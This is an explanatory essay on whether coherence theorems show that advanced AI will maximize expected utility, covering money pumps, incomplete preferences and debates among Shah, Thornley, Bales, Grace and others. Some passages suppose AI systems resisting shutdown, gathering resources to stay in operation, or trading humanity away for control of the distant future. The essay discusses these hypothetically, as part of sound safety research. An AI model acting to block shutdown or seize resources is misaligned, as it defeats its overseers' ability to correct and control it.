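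The old problem can also return in the prize-room example. Suppose the final state records which door the agent used, and going straight earns three extra points. "Room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are now different final states. If going straight leads from the front door to A and from the side door to B, the policy that looked inconsistent is now the best one. The theorem applies only where different paths lead to the same state, which never happens if states contain their own history. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the same point more generally, and Wentworth agreed that it was technically correct.

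Byrnes didn't think this mattered much in practice. A preference for never using one's little finger could in principle be a preference about where certain air molecules will be on 1 January 2050, but nobody could measure that. As far as anyone can tell, there are many ways to reach the same end in the real world. For example, an agent that cares only about what is written in a ledger in 2050 could do anything it liked for 25 years and then hack the ledger. If nobody could ever alter the ledger, Byrnes would say that the agent's preferences are really about histories.

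A different commenter objected that the theorem assumes what coherence theorems are usually meant to prove. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences and derived a utility function, whereas Wentworth and Lorell start with values on final states and ask which policies fit them. The commenter also asked why a superintelligence should be among the agents that care about final states. Wentworth replied that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave as if it were maximizing a utility function over things far away. This claim applies to systems that already steer the distant future, so it doesn't establish whether an intelligent system will be one of them.

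### Limits on how utility may depend on the past

Some utility functions fall between those defined on states and those defined on complete histories, and let the past matter a little. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) added conditions of increasing strength to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and worked out what kind of utility function each one allows. Memorylessness means the agent can ignore how it reached a state when it compares what might happen next. Additivity means the utility of a history is a sum of rewards, one for each step, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Path-obliviousness means only the starting state and the final state matter. Every state s then has a number Φ(s), and the utility of a history is the change in Φ from start to finish.

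If the city is the only thing a state records, Ngo's round trip shows how much each condition excludes.

| Condition | Utility of a history | Can the circle be worth $150 in fares? |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms alone | Any number at all | Yes, if the traveller likes the circle as a whole |
| Memorylessness | Reward for the first step, plus a multiple of the utility of the rest | Yes, if the traveller enjoys the drives |
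| Additivity | Sum of the rewards for each step | Yes, if each drive is worth $60, for example |
| Path-obliviousness | Φ(end) − Φ(start) | No, because Φ(F) − Φ(F) = 0 |

Limiting memory is therefore not enough to give the claim content. If rewards can attach to actions, Skalse and colleagues' reward function still fits any policy that depends only on the current state, including an aimless one. Path-obliviousness excludes such functions, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh offer it as a description of goal-seeking agents, so anyone who imposes it on a future AI system has assumed that the system seeks goals.

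The reader who thought that people had always meant states also suggested a compromise, in which the utility from each state would be proportional to the time the agent spends in it. An agent that prefers an hour in A to an hour in B must then also prefer ten hours in A to ten hours in B. This excludes Shah's function, and it excludes paying to travel in circles, since the traveller could stay in the best of the three cities without paying. It also excludes some ordinary human preferences, though the reader expected it to allow for everything people care about. Many people would rather spend a week in Rome than a week at home, but would rather spend a year at home than a year in Rome.

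A reader of Ngo's post proposed treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimization process in our world, such as a company training an AI system or evolution by natural selection, is likely to select for one over the other. No such process is likely to select for one random order of a robot's twitches over another, so both orders count as the same outcome and no utility function can assign them different values. This rules out the utility function tailor-made for the twitching robot but still allows the thousand-year book. The proposal relies on facts about what the processes that shape AI systems select for.

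Shah's answer was much the same in both discussions. The theorem works whether the outcomes are states or histories, so it doesn't determine which of them an AI system will care about, and limiting utility to states is a further assumption. He doubted that even this assumption would be enough, unless the states were very coarse, recording only the features that humans care about. He was willing to argue about which goals to expect, given what we know about the people and processes that build AI systems, but he didn't think coherence arguments added much. He objected that people presented expected utility as a theory of rationality that any intelligent system would fit, without mentioning that their conclusion depended on what the system cares about. The reader who had proposed the time rule replied that they hardly disagreed, and that the post had seemed to make a stronger claim than it did.

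## Do coherence theorems show that advanced AI will maximize expected utility?

Shah and Ngo asked what would follow if an advanced AI system satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, questioned the earlier step, which says that a capable system will satisfy the axioms because it would otherwise lose things it values. He set out that reasoning as follows:

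1. Some theorems state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its preferences fit the maximization of expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So their preferences will fit the maximization of expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley checked the theorems that writers on AI had cited for the first premise and concluded that none supports it.

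| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit some utility function | They don't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
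| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It mentions neither preferences nor dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | Policies that no other policy dominates maximize expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes that preferences are complete and transitive |

Omohundro had proposed deriving the theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Thornley replied that the derivation leaves out completeness and continuity, and that Omohundro confuses transitivity with the absence of circular preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York and New York to Chicago, but can't compare Memphis with Chicago, violates transitivity but will never drive in circles.

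The remaining arguments are about money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leaves it worse off by its own standards. The most thorough treatment is Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends all four axioms. But its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

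### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Thornley argued that an agent can also lack a preference without being indifferent. This possibility can be easy to miss, because an agent that has to choose will choose something either way. He distinguished it from indifference by adding a small bonus, or sweetening, to one lottery.

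Suppose you can have either of two pots, each containing ten dollars, and you don't mind which. You are indifferent, so if somebody adds a dollar to one pot, you will want that one. Now suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you have no preference. If somebody adds a dollar to the egg, you may well still have no preference. Thornley calls a lack of preference that survives such an improvement a preferential gap.

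No utility function fits a preference like that. The album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar. But you prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, so those two can't have the same utility.

Decision theorists have long doubted completeness. In 1962 Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, a judgement that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) takes up. That paper also shows that giving up completeness makes independence harder to defend. Suppose an agent wants more apples and more oranges, but has no rate for exchanging one for the other. A coin toss that pays three apples or three oranges yields 1.5 of each on average. The usual models of incomplete preferences, all of which imply independence, therefore rank the toss above a guaranteed apple and orange. Yet the agent doesn't prefer either three apples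 or three oranges to one of each. The paper proposes that nobody should prefer a lottery unless at least one of its outcomes is better than some outcome of the alternative. It proves that this principle conflicts with independence if the gaps in the agent's preferences cover a rich enough range of options.

### A money pump for completeness

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps, and Gustafsson later discussed it. Suppose an agent owns the egg and knows in advance that a dealer will offer to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar.

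| What the agent does | What it ends up with |
|---|---|
| Refuses the first swap | The egg (A) |
| Accepts the first swap and refuses the second | The album (B) |
| Accepts both swaps | The egg minus a dollar (A−) |

The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it may accept the first swap. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so it may accept the second. If it accepts both, it has pursued a dominated strategy, since it could have kept the egg and the dollar.

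But its preferences don't require it to accept both trades. Thornley proposed that an agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. This policy blocks the money pump, because an agent that has given up the egg will refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

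Thornley also proved that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down W and now has to choose between X and Y. The policy rules out X, because X is worse than W, so the agent has to take Y. This would go against its preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then Y would also be worse than W, and an agent that foresaw both options would have taken W.

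One commenter found a case in which following the policy is a mistake. Suppose an agent turns down $50 to take a coin toss that pays $200 or nothing, and it loses. If somebody then offers it $49, it must refuse under the policy, because it has already turned down $50. Thornley agreed, and limited the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved between the two choices.

Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences determine its choice at every step. It relies on the principle that only the options an agent can still reach affect whether its choice is rational. If that is right, an agent choosing between the album and the egg minus a dollar should ignore the egg it gave up. Thornley pointed out that Gustafsson was arguing about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI depends on a prediction about what advanced systems will do. That prediction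 relies on the assumption that they will ignore options they have passed up, even though remembering those options would save them from losses. Thornley saw little reason to assume that.

### Objections to Thornley's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the title of Thornley's post plainly wrong. In his view, a coherence theorem is any theorem that derives a property of an agent from principles the agent follows, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is an obvious example. He compared the post to an essay called "There are no voting impossibility theorems" that merely disputed the assumptions of those theorems. Thornley replied that people could use the term however they liked, but the first premise of the argument would still be false.

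Habryka's other objection was that completeness seems quite reasonable. He asked for a realistic case of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences, and another commenter suggested three:

- A system might find it too expensive to work out a preference between every pair of options.
- It might imitate human values, which contain gaps.
- It might be designed to fall back on a default action in unfamiliar situations, whatever trade someone offers.

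In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences so that people can turn them off. If an agent has a gap in its preferences between shutting down now and shutting down later, a small advantage to staying on doesn't create a preference, just as adding a dollar to the egg doesn't. The agent therefore has no reason to give anything up to block the off switch. An indifferent agent would start to resist as soon as staying on became slightly better.

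Yudkowsky also replied to the post, saying that whenever an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and he expected the agent not to object. Thornley answered that an agent following his policy would object. Yudkowsky then compared the argument to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future and a description of what it would do. Thornley replied that a rock does fit a utility function, since we can treat it as indifferent to everything, and that an agent with gaps in its preferences could be as powerful as anyone liked. But his example specified only the agent's preferences among A, A− and B, so it didn't fully meet Yudkowsky's request.

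Another objection is that an agent following Thornley's policy will gradually come to look as if it has complete preferences, because each time it turns something down, it rules out more of its later options. Thornley accepted this for an agent that has faced a wide enough variety of choices, but said it might take a very long time or never happen. For example, after choosing the egg over the album, the agent has to refuse to trade the egg for the album minus a dollar, but it can still lack a preference between the egg and the album.

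Thornley's assumption that agents know which trades are coming is more vulnerable. Consider an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. If it doesn't know about the later offers, it may choose C over A, then pay a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A. It ends up with A and two pennies fewer than if it had chosen A at the start. An agent that could foresee those trades would choose A immediately. In the comments, Thornley said he had become less convinced that it is reasonable to assume foresight when predicting how AI systems will behave. He allowed that this might give us some reason to expect transitive preferences, though he still denied that any money pump establishes completeness.

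### Would an agent close its own gaps?

Wentworth once argued that a system with incomplete preferences needn't be exploitable. He later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and Lorell argued that such a system gains by committing itself to more complete preferences. They were responding to an earlier version of Thornley's shutdown proposal.

In their example, the system is the two of them sharing a pizza, and they accept a trade only if both prefer the new topping.

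| Topping | Wentworth's utility | Lorell's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

Suppose on 20 nights Wentworth and Lorell have mushroom pizza and somebody offers them anchovy, and on 40 nights they have anchovy and somebody offers them pepperoni. With their vetoes in place, they refuse every offer. They could instead sign a contract beforehand under which Wentworth gives up his veto and Lorell tosses a coin once to decide whether to give up his.

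| | Mushroom nights | Anchovy nights | Pepperoni nights | Wentworth's total utility | Lorell's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 140 |
| With the contract, on average | 0 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 160 |

The contract leaves the average number of anchovy nights unchanged and turns 20 mushroom nights into 20 pepperoni nights, so both expect to do better. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a randomized contract like this is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of those options and a third option. They conclude that a system has an incentive to keep closing such gaps until its preferences fit a utility function.

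Thornley objected in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument considers only one way to make decisions with incomplete preferences, vetoing each trade without looking ahead. He proposed the Caprice Rule instead. An agent following this rule never makes a series of trades if another available series has a result that is at least as good on each of its utility functions and better on at least one. Otherwise it chooses arbitrarily. If the pair can see that trading mushroom for anchovy will let them trade anchovy for pepperoni, the rule stops them from ending up with mushroom, so they don't need a contract.

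Agents that can't see the second trade coming won't know they missed anything, so they will have no reason to change their preferences. Thornley agreed that a designer who can look ahead might complete the preferences of an agent that can't, and that training might do the same. But coherence arguments are usually meant to show something different, that an advanced agent will correct itself. A designer who wants an agent that accepts shutdown might prefer to leave its preferences incomplete.

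Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead without knowing which trades it will get. Thornley extended his own rule to cover this uncertainty. If there is a 50% chance that trading mushroom for anchovy leads to an offer of pepperoni, the agent can treat the trade as a lottery between anchovy and pepperoni. It compares this lottery with keeping the mushroom pizza, and if it has a preferential gap between the two, it can choose either.

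A reader thought that keeping the mushroom pizza should still count as a mistake. The trade leads either to pepperoni, which is better than mushroom, or to anchovy, which isn't worse. Thornley replied that "not worse" is too weak a condition when there are gaps, because it produces circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers one option to another whenever it turns out better on one side of a coin and not worse on the other. With the egg and the album, this gives:

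- The album beats a toss between the album minus a dollar and the egg plus a dollar.
- That toss beats the egg.
- The egg beats a toss between the egg minus a dollar and the album plus a dollar.
- That toss beats the album.

Thornley conceded that an agent may have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences. An agent that prefers X to Y has reason to protect that preference, because losing it would lead to choices that look bad by its current standards. But turning a gap into a preference doesn't lead to any choice that the agent now objects to. He called this a serious limitation of his shutdown proposal. Wentworth made a related point, that the agents in Thornley's counterexamples were indifferent to completing their preferences rather than opposed to it.

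Sami Petersen made the case for gaps in preferences more formal in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He distinguished between an agent that can't be forced into a sure loss and one that also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, is meant to ensure the stronger property. The agent picks a plan that is acceptable at the time of choosing and wasn't worse earlier on than any other plan that is acceptable now. A commenter on the paper objected that the agent still loses its gaps under this rule, only sooner, because it settles everything at the first step instead of gradually.

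*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sides with Petersen and concludes that a rational agent need not be an expected utility maximizer. If so, whether AI systems have complete preferences depends largely on how people train them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the data used to align AI systems with human values generally come from people who had to pick one of two alternatives. They could not answer that the two were incomparable, so the data can record a preference between alternatives the person could not compare.

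### Paying a penny to avoid any risk

Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, a paper for the journal Philosophical Studies, examined the whole argument for artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that is at least roughly comparable to humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He divided it into three premises and rejected all of them:

- Exploitability: for each axiom, somebody could lead an agent that violates it into a guaranteed loss through a series of trades.
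- Avoidance: artificial general intelligence will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that a system behaves as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Bales argued that the exploitability argument fails for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, even if A costs it a penny, and prefers B to C. It also always chooses B over a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Always choosing B violates continuity, which requires some such gamble to be as good as B.

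Now suppose the agent holds a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, and is offered A in its place for a penny. The agent prefers A minus a penny to B, and B to the gamble, so it accepts. It would also pay a penny to remove a 1% risk of C, or even a risk of one in a trillion. An expected utility maximizer would stop paying once the risk was small enough. If avoiding C were worth a million times as much to it as a penny, it would pay to remove a risk of one in a thousand but not one in a billion.

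Each penny buys a real reduction in risk, so the agent hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss, though its behaviour may look foolish. Bales called this "quasi-exploitation" and doubted that advanced AI would necessarily avoid it. A system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. This wouldn't make the system easy to cheat. If a stranger promised an infinite benefit for £100, the system would have to assess whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

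One response is to use a model that doesn't require continuity, though with fewer axioms it may tell us less about what a system will do. Another is to assume continuity because it makes the model simpler, without claiming that the risk of exploitation will lead a system to satisfy it. Bales thought the second option was worth taking seriously.

Bales and Thornley disagree about completeness. Bales suspects that the exploitability argument for it succeeds for his purposes, though he doesn't defend this in detail. He defines an agent's preferences by how it would choose and wants to model its behaviour, whereas he takes Thornley to be asking whether AI will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. Thornley thinks that gaps in an agent's preferences can show up in behaviour too, once we settle what those preferences are about. For example, an agent might sometimes choose the egg and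 sometimes the album, and keep doing so after a dollar is added to the egg. Bales adds that if Thornley is right, modified versions of his own responses to the continuity problem might still work.

### Why a capable system might remain exploitable

The case for expecting advanced AI to avoid exploitation is that much effort will go into making it competent. Engineers will improve it, companies will replace weaker systems with stronger ones, and AI itself will help with the work. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this effort should tend to remove exploitability.

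Bales pointed out that companies also face strong pressure to make good decisions, yet many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose a board has three members who rank three plans as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose a board's three members vote on plans X, Y and Z. Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to choose Z over X. If the board starts with Z and each change costs $1,000, it could vote to switch to Y, then to X, and then back to Z, and end up $3,000 poorer with the plan it started with. The board's preferences are intransitive even though each member's are transitive. Companies presumably keep using majority votes because such exploitation rarely causes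 serious trouble, or because voting has benefits that outweigh it.

Greater intelligence may even make the axioms harder to satisfy. Bales cites evidence, which he doesn't consider decisive, that many nonhuman animals come close to satisfying them while humans violate them. An agent that notices more detail in the world can have more detailed preferences, and so more opportunities to be inconsistent.

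He also thought that immunity to money pumps would be less beneficial than it seems. An agent loses nothing from a flaw in its preferences unless somebody or something exploits it. An exploiter would usually have to know about the flaw, want to use it, and have the right goods to trade, such as some of a rare mineral if the flaw concerned that mineral. And an agent that satisfies every axiom can still lose its money to fraud, threats or somebody who understands the stock market better.

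Immunity also has drawbacks. Effort spent on making preferences consistent could instead go into teaching the system about financial markets. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable, although a system could use a coarser model or an approximation. An AI system designing its successor might also not want to remove inconsistencies in the preferences it passes on. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It could make the successor's preferences transitive by replacing the last preference with a preference for A over C. The successor would then pay to exchange C for A, which the original system considers a change for the worse.

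Bales concluded that the drawbacks of complete immunity to money pumps probably outweigh the benefits. This is a judgement about likely drawbacks, so it doesn't rule out a system that is immune to the money pumps it is most likely to meet.

### Two things left free to vary

Bales argued that even if advanced AI did behave as if it maximized expected utility, we could infer nothing from that alone about what it would do. Like Shah, he pointed out that for any agent, some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes, even if it pays to make a series of trades that leave it with what it started with.

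Restricting the utility function isn't enough because, as Ngo had noted, suitable beliefs can also justify almost any behaviour. Bales suggested assuming that an advanced system's probabilities would be fairly well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

Predicting an AI system's behaviour also requires limits on what its utility function could be, and Bales saw two ways to look for them. If future systems descend from current techniques, research on current systems might show what kinds of goals to expect. Alternatively, successful agents might tend to have fairly simple utility functions, perhaps because these are easier to compute. Neither approach would be enough unless the goals made the system's behaviour important to us. A system that gets one unit of utility for every chess game won, with no limit on when or where, would have reason to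 gather resources and stay in operation. A system with a simple goal that it could complete within a few hours might not have those reasons.

Bales thought a weaker version of the argument could still work. Pressure to avoid exploitation may push advanced AI toward behaving like an expected utility maximizer, especially in situations that it often encounters or where others are likely to exploit it. Proponents would need to use fewer axioms, or find another justification for those that the need to avoid exploitation doesn't support, and they would have to defend specific claims about the system's goals. Bales suggested that once we knew enough about those goals, we might learn more from that knowledge than from the expected utility model, though he would still keep the model as one of several.

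## What do defenders of coherence arguments reply?

Some defenders reply that the critics have refuted an argument nobody made. Shah mainly targeted Yudkowsky's Stanford talk and his essay on coherent decisions. Both seemed to Shah to claim that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and similar results imply that an intelligent system will be goal-directed.

### What Yudkowsky claimed

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky's essay on Arbital, starts with people who want things. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than if she hadn't traded. If she wants apples, a condition Yudkowsky states, her trades were a mistake no matter how much she values oranges.

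He also turns the two money gambles into a way to lose money. You get nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you get $1 million if a switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, you are choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so if you share the majority's preferences, you pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, you are choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back to A, and you have lost two cents with the switch back where it started.

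Yudkowsky says these examples are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs, and they don't settle what anyone should value. His general conclusion is that if an agent does as well as it can at something, an observer must be able to describe it as placing consistent relative values on everything it is trying to get. This assumes that the agent already has goals. But at the end of the essay he recommends probabilities and utilities as the default description of a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence that we can't see running in circles, without repeating the condition that it must want something.

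In his other Arbital essay, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky predicts that highly optimized AI systems will look coherent. He argues that incoherence causes visible waste, such as $150 in fares for a round trip, and that any strong and general process of improvement will tend to remove such waste. The improvement might come from programmers who object to the fares, from training, or from the system itself once it notices the loss, and it doesn't require any knowledge of decision theory.

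Yudkowsky doesn't predict perfect coherence, which would take too much computation. Suppose somebody asks an AI system how probable it is that a mathematical statement A is true, and later how probable it is that A and B are both true, where B is a useful step in proving A. Thinking about B may make the system more confident in A, so its second answer may be higher than its first, although A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. Yudkowsky predicts only that people won't be able to name a large inconsistency of this kind in advance, because the system could easily remove any that people could easily foresee.

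Yudkowsky listed several ways this prediction could fail. The process that makes a system powerful might fail to detect some kind of incoherence, or the incoherence might do too little damage to be worth fixing. Developers might also get a powerful system by running known algorithms on a huge amount of computing power while preventing the system from improving itself. He gave a 75% probability that an AI system powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have gone through strong, general optimization. He also advised developers not to make coherence a "load bearing premise" of a safety plan without other safeguards, since something better than expected utility might exist.

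One reader of Shah's post cited these conditions to show that Yudkowsky had never claimed that intelligence alone makes a system an expected utility maximizer. Another replied that many people in AI safety seemed to believe it anyway. The conditions do support the first reader's point, but they are conditions for coherence, and a robot that only twitches can be coherent without being goal-directed in the substantive sense.

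Other well-known versions of the argument also assume goals at the start. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the post that began the dispute, Shah quotes Omohundro's definition of an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky mentions that programmers have given the AI "objects of concern". Shah thought this was where the assumption of goal-directedness came in, and could see why people might not notice it. So neither work derives goals from a theorem, but a listener who misses the assumption hears the four-step argument that Shah used to hear.

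### A theory of agents that already have goals

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, defended Yudkowsky in a review of Shah's post. Kosoy read Yudkowsky as claiming that a goal-directed agent must be an expected utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematical model for such agents. We can't infer from this claim whether any particular AI system will be goal-directed.

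Shah answered that it didn't much matter whether the stronger claim was in the texts, because readers came away believing it. He said he would have found his post extremely useful about a year before he wrote it, and that other people had told him it helped them. When critics said he was missing the point of expected utility arguments, he agreed and said he was doing so deliberately. He was claiming only that the arguments for AI risk rested on intuitions rather than provable theorems, not that they were wrong.

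Kosoy's reading clears Yudkowsky of the fallacy but makes the theorem less useful in an argument about risk. Kosoy accepted that any policy maximizes some utility function, and that knowing goal-directed agents maximize expected utility "doesn't buy us much" without further constraints. The model of learning Kosoy was developing didn't look like expected utility maximization. Kosoy concluded that the assumptions behind the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem were not good enough for studying goal-directed behaviour, and that finding better ones was a worthwhile research problem.

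The two did disagree about how far intelligence can be separated from goals. Kosoy argued that protecting humanity from dangerous AI would take sophisticated long-term plans for the physical world, and that the ability to make such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah replied with his example of Google Maps, which plans routes without trying to gather resources, and suggested that a more capable planner might likewise find plans that people could carry out to get what they want. Kosoy thought Google Maps was irrelevant because it works only within a map that people gave it. A generally intelligent system, Kosoy argued, builds its own model of the world, and any sufficiently sophisticated model will include the fact that resources are useful.

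Kosoy also thought it made little difference who carries out the plan. If people follow a plan they can't understand, they are acting as an extension of the AI. If they can understand it, they might as well check it and let the AI carry it out.

This is a good reason to worry about systems that only give advice. But Kosoy's point about world models doesn't establish that such a system would seek resources for itself. A historian can know how generals captured cities without wanting to capture one. Knowing that resources are useful gives the system a reason to acquire them only if it has something to use them for.

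One defender, who had co-written an earlier paper that anticipated Shah's utility function, made a different argument, based on the limits of real machines. He cited Yudkowsky's analogy of an agent that behaves as if it understands mathematics except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Such an agent would be hard to build, and he thought it would be similarly hard to build a highly intelligent agent whose behaviour wasn't coherent in some ordinary sense. Shah replied that the analogy supports expecting an AI's beliefs to fit together, which is different from expecting it to have a goal.

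### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted that a coherent agent could twitch on the ground forever, but she thought Shah was applying the wrong test. Coherence matters if it makes some behaviours more probable than others, even if it rules none out. Similarly, a shop that opens early on Sundays could still sell pianos, but learning its hours should make you think it more likely that it sells bread.

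An obvious objection is that if every behaviour fits some utility function, then every system is already coherent, and nothing pushes it to change. Grace answered that a system's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour.

Her example is an assistant bot that arranges a gym membership for its user.

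| What the bot agrees to | Weekly price | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| A basic membership | $5 | The gym |
| An upgrade | $7 | The gym and morning classes |
| An off-peak discount | $6 | The gym, in the evenings only |

The user now pays a dollar more each week than the basic membership costs, and can't go to the morning classes that the upgrade was for. An outsider could still find preferences that justify all three steps, such as a liking for agreeing to things or for talking to the gym's sales bot. But if the bot wants its user to have a gym membership, preferably a better one, and more money, and it weighs these differently from one offer to the next, then it is wasting money that it wants its user to keep, and it has a reason to change.

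Grace anticipated the question of whether a system has preferences apart from its behaviour, and answered it with an example of two parked cars. The couple in one car are happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Neither car is moving, so their behaviour is the same, but the first will probably stay where it is, while the second may drive off once the couple settle their argument. To predict this, we have to know what is going on inside the cars.

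She saw three ways such a pressure could act. A system might correct its own preferences, its makers might correct them, or coherent systems might outcompete incoherent ones.

*Agency and Coherence* gives a simple model of competition in which each member of a population of replicators has a random set of reflexes that turn one situation into another. Most replicators go in circles, turning X into Y, Y into Z, and Z back into X. A few happen never to double back, and when they end up in a situation that helps them reproduce, they leave more copies. Once these coherent replicators are common, they can also exploit the incoherent ones, so incoherence becomes a greater disadvantage. The post adds that most machine learning systems train alone, where this pressure is weaker than it would be among rivals.

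A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* pointed out that the drawbacks of coherence can outweigh its benefits. Suppose a careful agent takes 1 minute per step, while a hasty one takes 0.99 minutes but has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step. On a task of 68 steps, the hasty agent has a 0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 50.5% chance of making no mistakes, so it is more likely than not to finish first. On longer tasks, the careful agent usually finishes first. If this is right, competition should favour coherence most strongly in systems that carry out long plans.

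Competition may also favour systems that care about the distant future. One commenter on Shah's post imagined such a system offering humanity a trade in which people get whatever they want until 2200 and the system gets everything afterwards. People who act mainly on short-term concerns might accept.

### Does removing conflict make a system more goal-directed?

A system that just twitches could be coherent, so more coherence would not be worrying in itself. Grace therefore needed to show that systems usually become more goal-directed as they become more coherent. She offered this as a guess and gave several reasons for it.

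First, a system that resolves conflicts among its preferences will probably end up with preferences close to the ones it started with. Suppose a system trades red balls for blue balls and hasn't decided whether a red ball is worth ten blue ones or fifteen. It is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting something unrelated to balls. Similarly, an AI system that starts out caring about money or clicks will probably come to care about them more consistently, and is unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of twitches.

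Second, coherent systems waste less effort. If two people who want to go to different places take turns driving, the car won't get as far from where it started as it would if either of them drove the whole way. A system that stops working against itself in this way will have more effect on the world.

This is plausible, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Grace's. Resolving a conflict makes a system better at pursuing its existing goals, but doesn't necessarily make those goals larger or longer-term. Once the gym bot's preferences are consistent, it might buy the $5 membership and do nothing else. The couple might decide to go home. A system can also avoid losing money without settling on one price for a red ball, as Thornley's agents do by remembering what they have turned down.

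Some odd preferences are coherent, so a system has no internal pressure to change them. Grace described a system that always values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the system then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better. This gives the owner a reason to change the system.

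Grace said that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and she did not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. The pressure has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, since many people still insist on the inconsistent choices between the money gambles. She added that this is weak evidence about AI, because computers designed by people have quickly learned to do things that humans took hundreds of thousands of years to evolve. If a system has nothing like preferences, coherence arguments don't obviously apply to it.

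In a footnote, Grace also doubted whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become more coherent. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Similarly, an agent with contradictory preferences may be able to justify becoming less coherent as well as more coherent. She suspected, though, that such agents often do want to reform in practice, as people do when they notice that their desires conflict.

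### What counts as a preference?

Ngo replied that Grace had not dealt with his main concern, which was that he didn't know what it meant for a real agent to be an expected utility maximizer, and didn't think anyone else did. He did not deny that agents with weak goals have reason to become expected utility maximizers. Grace had said that coherence depends on a system's internal preferences, but she suggested that a preference was a tendency to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. Ngo thought that because this definition is in terms of behaviour, it was open to Shah's original objection.

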